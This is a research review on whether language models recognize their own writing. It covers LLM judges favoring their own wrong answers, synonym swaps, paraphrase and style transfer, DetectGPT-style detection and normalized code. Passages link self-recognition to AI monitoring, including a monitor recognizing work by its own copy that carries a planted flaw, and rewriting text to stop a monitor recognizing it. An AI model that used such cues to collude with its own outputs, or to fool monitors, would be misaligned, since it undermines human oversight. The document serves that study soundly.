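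A judge can favor its own wrong answer without recognizing it, by misreading the passage the same way twice. Mahbub and Feng therefore asked the judges separately which of the two answers they had written. In the harmful cases, claiming an answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63. A correlation can't show which caused which, so Mahbub and Feng then tried to reduce recognition and see whether preference fell with it. They had Llama 3.3 70B make the two-word synonym swaps in the judge's stated reason.

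Recognition fell significantly in the harmful cases, most for the stronger judges, and the judges chose the correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the experiment with four more judges and gave exact figures for them. The table below shows overall recognition rates, and preference figures for the harmful cases only.

| Judge | Identifies own answer, before (%) | After (%) | Prefers own wrong answer, before (%) | After (%) |
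|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 67.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2 | 42.8 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3 | 7.1 | 73.2 | 66.5 |

All the changes are in the expected direction, but they are small. GPT-OSS and Kimi still identified their own answers about as well as before, and still preferred their own wrong answers in more than two thirds of the harmful cases. Mistral fits poorly with the theory that recognition drives self-preference. It attributed more than 90% of its own answers to the competitor, yet it preferred its own wrong answer 73% of the time. Its self-preference also fell the most, although its recognition barely changed.

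The swaps also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. Self-preference is harmless when the judge's own answer is correct, but an edit that reduces a judge's preference for its own wrong answers can also reduce its preference for its correct ones. Across both kinds of cases, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points. It fell by 1.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown strong harmful self-preference.

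Human raters, five for each of the 500 answers, did not find that the new words made the answers worse, but a language model might still react to flaws that people miss. In the more informative control, outside judges' preferences shifted less than the author's did, so poorer wording may explain some of the effect but not the author's stronger reaction.

### Why so small an edit might matter

Mahbub and Feng chose synonyms because of an idea from research on detecting machine-written text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed that a text written by a model tends to lie near a local peak of that model's probability. The model chose words that it considered likely, so most small changes make the text less likely. People choose words for other reasons, so a small change to a human text may make it either more or less likely in the model's estimation. The size of the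 drop is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(x')],$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $x$, $x'$ is a slightly altered version of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many such versions. A large positive $d$ suggests that the model wrote the text.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has written "The council postponed the vote until March", which has a log probability of −20.0. Changing "postponed" to "deferred" lowers it to −23.1, changing "vote" to "ballot" lowers it to −24.6, and changing "until" to "till" lowers it to −22.8. The three versions average −23.5, so $d = -20.0 - (-23.5) = 3.5$. A journalist has written "The council kicked the vote into March", which has a log probability of −31.0. One small change makes this sentence more likely, at −29.4, and two others make it less likely, at −32.6 and −31.9. These average −31.3,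 so $d$ is only 0.3.

Now suppose someone changes "postponed" to "deferred" before the test. The edited sentence scores −23.1. One nearby version restores "postponed" and scores −20.0, and two others score −26.2 and −25.4. The three versions average about −23.9, so $d$ falls from 3.5 to 0.8. Changing one word has made the sentence look much more like a human's. The example exaggerates the effect, because one word in seven is a larger share than two words in a paragraph.

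Mitchell and colleagues hid random two-word stretches covering 15% of the words in each text and had a separate model fill the gaps. They repeated this up to 100 times per text. They then divided $d$ by the spread of the results, which made detection slightly more accurate. On news articles, a machine-written text scored higher than a human-written one 97% of the time, averaged over five models, compared with 87% for the best earlier method.

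The link to a peak comes from calculus. If $f$ is the log probability and $z$ is a small random step that is equally likely in opposite directions, the slope of $f$ cancels out on average and only its curvature remains:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+z)] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the second derivatives of $f$ in every direction. At a peak $f$ curves downwards, so this sum is negative and $d$ is positive. Text doesn't vary continuously, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to an imagined space in which nearby points are texts with similar meanings.

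If judges recognized their own answers in a similar way, replacing two words would move an answer off its probability peak and make it harder to recognize. Mahbub and Feng don't show that recognition works like this, because they recorded the judges' verdicts but not the probabilities of the texts. A detector also computes $d$ explicitly by scoring many altered versions, while a judge reads each answer once. Reading produces a probability for every alternative word at each position, so the judge could have the necessary information, but that information may not affect its verdict.

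Ackerman and Panickssery's results give some reason to doubt that it has any. They measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model on average. The chat model's own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, so picking the text with lower perplexity would have been almost perfect. For CNN summaries, it would have been right 80% of the time. But when the model compared its own texts with human ones, its choices were almost uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.04 to 0.06). In most comparisons, it would have done better by following perplexity alone. This evidence comes from one small model, and perplexity differs from $d$, which compares a text with its neighbors. Still, it shows that a model's probabilities can contain a very good signal of its own authorship that the model doesn't use when asked.

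The peak also suggests that the synonym results could arise without recognition, if judges simply prefer text they find predictable. A judge's own answer is at a peak of that judge's probability but not of another judge's, so the same two synonyms would lower the answer's probability more for its author than for other judges. The author's preference would then shift most, as it did in the control with outside judges. This would also explain how Mistral could favor answers that it didn't recognize. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to measure how much each swap lowered the answer's probability, then check whether preference followed that drop or the judge's claims of authorship. Self-preference rose when Mahbub and Feng had each judge reword its competitor's whole answer in the judge's own style, so word choice was not the judges' only cue.

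### Noticing the edit itself

A model might also detect that someone has changed its text, without being asked who wrote it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this in 19 open-weight models, using a much cruder edit than replacing a word with a synonym. While a model was answering a simple factual question, software replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model was tested on 100 questions with 101 different replacements.

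In all 19 models, the tokens after a replacement were on average more surprising to the model than the tokens of an unaltered answer. Between 62 and 97% of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Between 1 and 46% remarked that a word was out of place, and fewer than 0.1% said that it had been substituted. Models that did comment tended to invent an innocent cause. One Gemma model explained the word "scarf" with "I was trying to be playful", and a Qwen model treated "doormat" as a typo in the user's question. The size of the rise in surprise didn't predict how often a model commented. GPT-OSS 20B had the largest rise but flagged the odd word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5 14B flagged it in 46% after a rise a third as large.

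The rise in surprise does not indicate self-recognition, because any model would find a stray "canoe" hard to predict in anyone's text. The models almost never explained the problem correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Cetoli never asked them whether anyone had interfered, and the software kept replacing "the" in whatever they wrote about the problem.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could spot changes that another model had made to their stories, in an experiment based on the mirror test that biologists use with animals. One model could be good at spotting a second model's changes even when the second was bad at spotting the first's. This suggests that success depends on how conspicuous the editor's style is as well as on how well the author recognizes its own style. A reader who had written none of the story might also notice a passage that doesn't match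 its surroundings, so a model can find the change without recognizing the rest as its own.

More text did not help here either, and accuracy fell as the stories got longer. Some of that drop may be because a longer story has more places to choose from, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Changes near the beginning and end were the hardest to find, perhaps because a passage there has the author's own writing on only one side for comparison.

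## Paraphrase and style transfer of whole texts

Rewording a whole answer can help judges recognize their own answers, although one would expect such a large change to hide the author better than swapping two synonyms does. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge reword its rival's answer, the judges identified their own answers more often than before. The effect of a paraphrase depends on whose answer is reworded and which model rewords it.

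A judge that compares its own answer with a rival's may see one or both after they have been paraphrased. If a third model rewrites the judge's answer, neither text is in the judge's style. If the judge rewrites the rival's answer, both texts are. If a third model rewrites both, both are in the third model's style. A good paraphrase keeps the content in each case, including the facts each author picked and the conclusion it drew, so the judge may be able to recognize its own answer from the content alone.

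### The judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng used the same multiple-choice reading questions as in their synonym experiment, again with exactly one right answer in each pair. They paraphrased the rival's answer to keep its meaning but remove the difference in style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, although Mahbub and Feng had expected the paraphrase to reduce harmful self-preference more than the synonym swaps had.

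Mahbub and Feng attribute this to recognition working on several levels. In their account, when both answers have the same style, the judge picks the one whose claims it agrees with, a cue they call shared belief. Their test makes this cue unusually easy to use because exactly one answer in each pair is right, so the two answers always give different options. A judge can therefore work through the question again, arrive at the same option as last time, and pick the answer that contains it, without knowing anything about how it writes.

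This explains why recognition survives the paraphrase, but not so well why it rises. Suppose that style and content simply add up in the judge's decision:

$$P(\text{claims own answer}) = \sigma(s + c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $s$ is the evidence from style and $c$ is the evidence from content. With the invented values $s = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the judge claims its own answer 82% of the time. Making the styles equal sets $s$ to zero, and the figure drops to 73%. Losing a helpful cue should make recognition worse, and the synonym swaps had suggested that the judges' own wording was a helpful cue. So something else must have changed. Perhaps judges give content more weight once style no longer separates the answers, which is close to what Mahbub and Feng propose.

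Another possible explanation is that the paraphrase made the rival's answer worse. Only that answer was rewritten. In the harmful cases, the judge was restating the argument for an option it had rejected, and it may have blurred a detail that made the argument convincing. A judge that relied on the quality heuristic would then claim its own answer more often. Mahbub and Feng checked the synonym swaps for such damage but report no such check for the paraphrases.

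Which answer a judge should claim is also debatable. After the paraphrase, the judge has produced the wording of both texts, but the scoring counts only its original answer as its own. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) compares paraphrased text to the ship in the old puzzle, whose planks are replaced until none of the originals is left. The author could be whoever created the content or whoever transformed the text, and the paper concludes that the right choice depends on the use. For monitoring, authorship should follow the content, because a planted flaw is still the work of the copy that planted it, even if someone later rewords the text around it. Judges that went purely by wording would have had trouble choosing between the two texts. The actual judges chose their original answers more often than before the paraphrase, so they must have been using something besides wording.

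### One model's choice with another's reasons

Mahbub and Feng use a cross-over test to find out whether style or belief counts for more in the judge's choice. Suppose the judge originally chose option B, which is wrong, and the rival chose option C, which is right. The judge then sees B with a reason the rival wrote and C with a reason the judge itself wrote. It should stay with B if it goes by belief and switch to C if it goes by style.

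The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the right answer when they had written the reason for it. For the two weaker judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a rival's reason for their wrong option reinforced their choice, and their accuracy fell. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models are better at recognizing their own writing and prefer it even when it argues against their earlier choice.

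But both results could come from the quality of the reasons, since stronger models probably write more convincing ones. Most rivals of a weak judge are stronger, so the swap gives the wrong option a better argument and the right option a worse one, while for a strong judge it tends to do the reverse. A judge that always followed the better argument, without recognizing who wrote it, would produce the same split between strong and weak models. When the researchers looked only at reasons from the three stronger models, which should be closer in quality, the judges still switched, but less. Quality therefore probably accounts for part of the effect. The rest may be due to style, but the test measured only which answer the judges preferred, not whether they could identify the reasons they had written.

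### Rewriting by a third model

A developer who wanted to keep a monitor from recognizing its own work would probably have a third model rewrite it. No published test seems to have done this with prose, having a third model rewrite a judge's whole answer and then asking the judge whether it wrote it. Mahbub and Feng ran a similar test with code, using Qwen3-Coder 480B to restyle programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B without changing what the programs did. Each Llama model then compared its own restyled programs with those of six other models, again in cases where its own program was wrong.

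After the restyling, recognition fell in seven of the twelve pairings of judge and rival, rose in two and stayed the same in three. The judges chose the correct program more often in eight pairings and less often in none. But recognition was already low before the restyling. Llama 3.3 had identified its own program at most 36% of the time against any rival, usually claiming the rival's correct program instead. The restyler also kept the original comments, so any signs of authorship in them remained.

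One pairing fits poorly with the idea that restyling works by hiding the author. When Llama 3.3 compared its own programs with GPT-3.5's, restyling barely changed how often it identified its own, from 13.6% to 14.3%, but it preferred the correct program 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. The numbers are small, since 13.6% is what 3 programs out of 22 would give, so this pairing is weak evidence by itself.

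Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model rewrite both answers. They gave pairs of models 500 everyday requests and asked each model which of the two answers was better. To separate self-preference from real differences in quality, they compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of other models. If $\delta$ is how much better the judge's answer really is and $b$ is its bias towards its own answer, their score is

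$$\mathbb{E}\,[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)].$$

The score is how often the judge prefers its own answer minus how often the panel prefers the judge's answer. A judge that picks its own answer 60% of the time, while the panel picks it 50% of the time, scores 10 points.

DeepSeek-V3, which Chen and colleagues removed from the panel for this experiment, then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or humorous style. The table shows scores in percentage points for two pairs of models. The Llama models are base versions and the Qwen models are chat versions.

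| Judge | Rival | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference shrank in every row but did not disappear, and Chen and colleagues suggest that content may explain the remaining preference. They did not ask the models to identify their own answers, so the experiment does not directly test recognition.

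The smaller models' scores also need careful interpretation. In a separate check with the chat versions of the two Llama models, the panel preferred the smaller model's answer 34% of the time. A judge choosing at random would prefer it 50% of the time and so score 16 points without any bias towards itself. If rewriting made the two answers closer in quality and raised the panel's figure to 45%, the same judge would score only 5. A large drop in a weak judge's score may therefore mean only that the answers became closer in quality. Chen and colleagues checked that rewriting had little effect on the answers' meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts, but two answers can keep their meanings and still become closer in quality.

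Both studies gave the two answers the same style, but self-preference rose in one and fell in the other. The difference in tasks may explain this. Two good answers to an everyday request can agree with each other, whereas the reading questions forced the judge and its rival to disagree, so shared belief could have more influence. The rewriting also differed. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers, so any loss of quality would have affected both, while in the judge-paraphrase experiment it could affect only the rival's. Rewriting both answers to the reading questions would help separate these explanations, but Mahbub and Feng leave that for future work.

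### Styles adopted while writing

A prompt can change a model's style without a separate paraphraser, so the text is still entirely the model's own output but may look nothing like its usual writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B would still claim such text as its own. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries, either as the ordinary assistant or in one of the characters, and was asked who had written each one. G. recorded the probability it gave to the answer "Me".

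As the ordinary assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written in its ordinary style, and a much lower probability for human summaries. It gave 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written after a one-line instruction to be a pirate.

The model also identified text it hadn't written as its own. It was similarly confident that it had written its base version's summaries. G. interprets this as the model treating them as something it could have produced, so "Me" in this test seems to mean roughly "this is how I write".

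When the model read in character, every character claimed its own summaries more readily than any other reader did, with an average probability of 0.78. The readers fell into two groups that almost never claimed each other's text. The ordinary assistant, the librarian, the professor and a few others formed one group and tended to claim text from others within it. The pirate, the dragon, the poet and other vivid characters formed the second group.

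Within the vivid group, recognition often went only one way. As a pirate, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's. If the model were measuring how similar two characters sound, these figures should be about equal. G. suggests that a model playing a vivid character compares how well that character and the ordinary assistant each predict the text, and claims the text if the character predicts it much better. As a pirate, the model could then claim a dragon's summary just because it is so unlike the assistant's writing. The model's token probabilities give this hypothesis some support, and G. and Lindsey found a related effect of character on entropy.

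The experiment shows that the same model can give opposite answers about the same text, depending on the prompt it has when reading. The model may have been able to identify its pirate text despite the low figure. It had no reason to think that it might have been playing a pirate, so "someone else" was a sensible guess. A model told to be a pirate while reading may say "Me" because of that instruction. To call this self-recognition, we would need to know how the pirate reader judged pirate-style text by people or other models, which G. doesn't report.

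Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, tried a disguise closer to what a student might use. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 25 computing questions, such as how binary search works. They first answered normally, then again with instructions to avoid sounding like an AI by varying their sentences, adding colloquialisms and small imperfections, and dropping their usual headings. All three models then judged whether an AI or a human had written each answer, and did the same for 25 human texts from before 2020. The study therefore tested detection of AI text rather than self-recognition.

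The table shows the number of correct labels out of 25 when each model judged its own answers and the human texts. The last two columns give the balanced accuracy calculated from these counts, for ordinary and disguised answers.

| Judge | Own ordinary answers | Own disguised answers | Human texts | Ordinary (%) | Disguised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 | 22 | 3 | 56 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 4 | 18 | 84 | 44 |
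| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 1 | 17 | 84 | 36 |

GPT-4's apparent resistance to the disguise does not show that it recognized its own answers, because it labeled them and the human texts in exactly the same proportions, calling 22 of the human texts AI. Claude and Gemini scored below chance because they called their own disguised answers human more often than they did the real human texts. Those texts came from textbooks, research papers and class materials, so many were probably formal, and the two models may have taken informality as a sign of a human writer.

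Models were not clearly better at detecting their own disguised answers than other models were. GPT-4 detected 22 of its own, and Claude and Gemini each detected 21 of GPT-4's. Gemini detected one of its own, while Claude detected four of Gemini's and GPT-4 detected none. Claude and Gemini each detected four of Claude's answers, and GPT-4 detected all 25. The samples are small, and each model judged each text only once.

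The disguise also introduced a new pattern. In the examples Burger and colleagues print, all three models begin their disguised explanation of binary search with the word "Alright", and two then describe looking up a name in a phone book. A program trained on such answers could probably learn to spot them quite easily, even though the models that wrote them mostly could not.

### What remains after rewriting

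In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a response, then tested how well this worked on rewritten text. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and used 10,000 for training. The models formed three groups: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3; the chat versions of four smaller open-weight models; and the base versions of those four. GPT-4o mini paraphrased every response, translated it into Chinese, or summarized it in one paragraph. The table shows the percentage of responses the classifiers attributed correctly.

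| Text | Five large chat models | Four small chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarized | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Paraphrasing barely reduces this kind of classifier's accuracy on chat models. Sun and colleagues conclude that a response's meaning does more to identify its source than its exact wording. For example, when another model compared responses from GPT-4o and Claude, it described GPT-4o's as detailed and full of background and Claude's as concise and direct, a difference that will remain if a paraphraser keeps all the information.

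However, layout could explain some of the result. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only elements such as headings, bold type and lists, their classifier still identified which of the five large models wrote a response 73.1% of the time. Translation into Chinese removes every English word but can leave the headings and lists in place. The summaries are better evidence that content matters, because reducing a response to one paragraph removes most of its layout. Accuracy on the summaries was 58.1%, much lower than on paraphrases but still almost three times chance. Modarres and colleagues' classifier also did far better than chance on reworded text without any formatting.

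A detectable signal in how a model processes a text can also survive paraphrase. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) planted a mark in the text of two small models by pushing their internal activity in a fixed random direction as they wrote. A classifier could later detect the mark from the model's activity as the model read the text. The researchers then paraphrased the marked text with DIPPER, a program that rewrites several sentences at a time. On free-form news writing, the classifier separated marked from human text almost as well as before. It did slightly worse when DIPPER had paraphrased the human text too, because paraphrased human text looked a little more like the marked text. Since the researchers planted this mark on purpose, its survival doesn't show that a model's natural habits would last as well.

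Some models can still identify who wrote a text after it has been paraphrased, at least when the author is human. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts by people, hiding the author's style but keeping the content. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then tried to name the author without a list of candidates. On private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On research papers, Claude's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Claude did best with authors it had rated as very familiar, correctly attributing 32 of 34 stories before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. Subject matter and opinions evidently still identify some people after a rewrite, provided the reader is familiar enough with them.

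Desai and colleagues didn't repeat this with AI-written text, and a new model may lack that kind of knowledge about its own writing, let alone about how that writing looks after a particular paraphraser has rewritten it. Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on thousands of labeled responses that GPT-4o mini had rewritten, so the classifiers could learn what Claude's writing looks like after GPT-4o mini has paraphrased it. Even on unaltered text, a classifier for the four small chat models was right only 40.3% of the time with ten training samples, compared with 96.3% after full training. A judge asked whether it wrote a paraphrased answer normally gets no labeled examples. The text may contain enough information to identify the judge as its author, but the judge would have to recognize which of the remaining features are its own.

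## Code with its comments, names and layout removed

Fixed rules can remove the comments, variable names and layout from code, and tests can confirm that the program still works, whereas nobody can be sure that a paraphrase of prose changed only the style. Barkhordar and Thapa normalized programs with such rules and found that the models had relied mostly on the removed features to recognize their own code. GPT-5 picked its own programs over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time before normalization and 45.2% afterwards. A simple classifier trained on normalized programs could still tell the two models' programs apart 94% of the time.

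### The programs and the questions

Five models wrote the main set of programs, all in Python. GPT-5 was the only flagship model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast are small or fast models, and DeepSeek-V3 is an older open-weight model. The five models solved 257 short exercises from the MBPP benchmark, 164 from HumanEval and 150 from DS-1000, which covers data handling. Seven more models solved only the MBPP exercises, so that judges could also compare programs by other authors.

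Barkhordar and Thapa allowed the models to include comments in their MBPP programs but didn't ask for them. For the other two benchmarks, they asked for descriptive names and for comments or a docstring, which made the models' programs more alike. They used only MBPP for the tests that compared two programs, and the models' habits differed most on that benchmark.

The first two of the four tasks were the pairwise and individual tests. In the third, a judge picked which of two programs a named author had written, and the judge didn't have to be either author. In the fourth, a model picked the better of two programs without being told who wrote them. Its instructions were to put correctness first and to ignore comments and formatting unless they affected correctness.

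### One program at a time

Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a model that can't tell authors apart, was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the model's own programs for which it answered yes, then the same percentage for other models' programs, then its balanced accuracy in brackets.

| Model | MBPP | HumanEval | DS-1000 |
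|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 / 0 (50.0) | 0 / 0 (50.0) | 0 / 0 (50.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 2 (49.4) | 4 / 2 (51.1) | 5 / 6 (49.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 / 80 (53.8) | 88 / 87 (50.9) | 59 / 58 (50.8) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76 / 72 (51.9) | 97 / 89 (54.0) | 89 / 72 (58.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 / 29 (54.4) | 31 / 24 (53.3) | 39 / 35 (51.7) |

The models differed far more in how readily they answered yes than in how well they recognized their code. Grok had the largest gap, answering yes for 89% of its own DS-1000 programs and 72% of the others. Only that result and Grok's HumanEval result remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Grok may therefore have some ability to recognize its code, but not enough to be useful. If half of a set of DS-1000 programs were Grok's, only about 55% of the programs it answered yes for would be its own.

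GPT-5 may have been able to tell the programs apart even though it never said yes. It declined to answer for 5 to 10% of the programs, usually explaining that it couldn't know whether it had written the code. The prompt also didn't indicate how many programs were its own, whereas St. Amand and colleagues told their models that half the texts were. Many models could have written a given short program, so "no" is a reasonable answer for a model that doesn't know how many of the programs are its own. GPT-5 might have given "yes" a slightly higher probability for its own code, but the experiment recorded only its answers.

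### Two programs side by side

In the pairwise test, by contrast, many scores were well above or below 50%. The next table lists the models by how often their own program was the longer of the two, with the most often first. Grok 4 Fast became unavailable before Barkhordar and Thapa could run its remaining pairs.

| Model | Rival | Own program longer (%) | Picked own program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
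| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 94 | 78.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 45.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33 | 31.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 39.5 |
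| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 29.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2 | 41.1 |

Across the 14 combinations, accuracy correlates at 0.93 with how often a model's own program is the longer one. DeepSeek usually wrote the shorter program and scored about 30% against every rival. Claude Haiku scored 83.9% against DeepSeek but only 31.5% against GPT-5, whereas a model that knew its own style should do reasonably well against most rivals.

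A simple rule produces much of this pattern. Suppose a model picks the longer program with probability $p$, whoever wrote it, and its own program is the longer one in a share $L$ of the pairs. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = pL + (1-p)(1-L).$$

Accuracy rises with $L$ at a slope of $2p - 1$. Barkhordar and Thapa measured a slope of 0.54, which gives a $p$ of 0.77. A model that picks the longer program 77% of the time would score 75% if its own program were longer in 97% of pairs, and 26% if it were longer in 5%. The actual scores were 81.9% for GPT-5 against Grok and 29.3% for DeepSeek against Gemini. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the models picked the longer program in most pairs (59 to 87%).

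Something besides length must also have led Claude Haiku to claim GPT-5's programs as its own. If length were the only cue, Claude Haiku's accuracy against GPT-5 would be $p$ when its own program was longer and $1 - p$ when it was shorter, which add up to 100%. The actual figures were 50.6% and 22.2%, which add up to about 73%. Type annotations, which state what kind of value each variable holds, are a likely cue because GPT-5 used them more.

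GPT-5 seems to have relied on documentation. In 199 of its pairs with Grok, exactly one program had a docstring, and GPT-5 picked that program 85.4% of the time. Claude Haiku and Gemini, like GPT-5, document almost all their programs. In pairs with them, GPT-5 picked the longer program about half the time and scored no better than chance. These results fit the quality heuristic if longer, better documented programs count as looking better.

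The models' errors were also fairly stable. When Barkhordar and Thapa repeated Claude Haiku's test against GPT-5 six months later, Haiku again scored 31.5%. Rewording the question raised Haiku's score by about 8 points and DeepSeek's by about 10, but both remained below chance.

### Telling styles apart but getting the names wrong

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, had the lowest score in the study. When shown pairs of programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it correctly identified Claude's program 7.8% of the time. Reversing its answers would have given an accuracy of 92.2%, so it could tell the two models' programs apart very well but usually named the wrong author.

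A judge could also score this low by always picking the program that looked better, if that was usually Gemini's. To test this, Barkhordar and Thapa also asked the judge which program Gemini had written. A judge that ignores the name and picks the better-looking program gives the same answer to both questions, while one that attributes each style to the wrong model gives different answers, both wrong. The table shows how often each happened, in percent, with the rates expected from guessing in the first row.

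| Judge | Authors | Same program for both names | Both names right | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | any two | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.9 | 7.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiMo-V2-Pro | 27.0 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | 29.0 | 60.8 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 | 90.2 | 7.1 | 2.7 |

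GPT-5.3-Codex swapped Claude and Gemini on 68.1% of pairs, so it could tell the two styles apart but matched each to the wrong model. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually picked the longer, documented program whichever name it was asked about. As a result, it was right 77.3% of the time about Claude Haiku and 27.1% of the time about DeepSeek, so the higher score doesn't show that it knew Claude's style.

Barkhordar and Thapa offer two explanations for the swapped names. GPT-5.3-Codex may associate documented code with Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did write docstrings for 98% of the MBPP exercises, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them for only 7 of 257. Alternatively, GPT-5.3-Codex may rate Claude Opus as the stronger of the two models and attribute the more polished program to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, a model could also fail to recognize its own code because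 it relies on wrong or outdated information about how its family writes.

Only two results in this task beat every simple rule that Barkhordar and Thapa tried. One depended on a formatting accident. The researchers had asked for code between two markers, and the model Codestral left a stray marker in 79 of its 257 programs. GPT-5 identified Codestral's program 72.2% of the time when the stray marker was there and 50.0% when it wasn't. The other result is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.3-Codex distinguished Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs from GPT-5's 76.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best rule. It may have recognized GPT-5's style, since both models come from OpenAI.

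### An example of normalization

The following function, written for this report as an example, counts the readings above a limit. It is in the style of a model that documents its code.

```python
def count_above(readings: list, limit: float) -> int:
    """Return how many readings exceed the limit."""
    total = 0
    for value in readings:
        # Skip missing readings
        if value is None:
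            continue
        if value > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Normalization strips the docstring, the comment and the type annotations, gives the inputs and variables neutral names, and standardizes the layout:

```python
def count_above(v0, v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v0:
        if v3 is None:
            continue
        if v3 > v1:
            v2 += 1
    return v2
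```

The function keeps its own name because the tests call it by that name. Imported names and text in quotation marks also stay, so a model's typical error messages would survive. So does the way it solves the problem. Another model might have written the same function in one expression, which would look like this after normalization:

```python
def count_above(v0, v1):
    return len([v2 for v2 in v0 if v2 is not None and v2 > v1])
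```

Both versions do the same job, but one is much longer. Normalization left similar differences in the real programs. On MBPP, it cut the average length of GPT-5's programs from 18.2 lines to 10.3 and Claude Haiku's from 15.2 to 6.4. Grok's programs had little documentation to remove and went from 7.3 lines to 6.1. GPT-5's programs were still the longest of the five models'.

### What happened to recognition

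The next table shows the four pairwise tests that Barkhordar and Thapa repeated on normalized code. The last two columns show how well the best simple rule and the trained classifier did on the normalized programs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Rival | Original code | Normalized code | Best rule, normalized | Classifier, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9 | 45.2 | 85.2 | 93.9 |
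| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5 | 56.5 | 85.9 | 93.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 84.0 | 95.1 |

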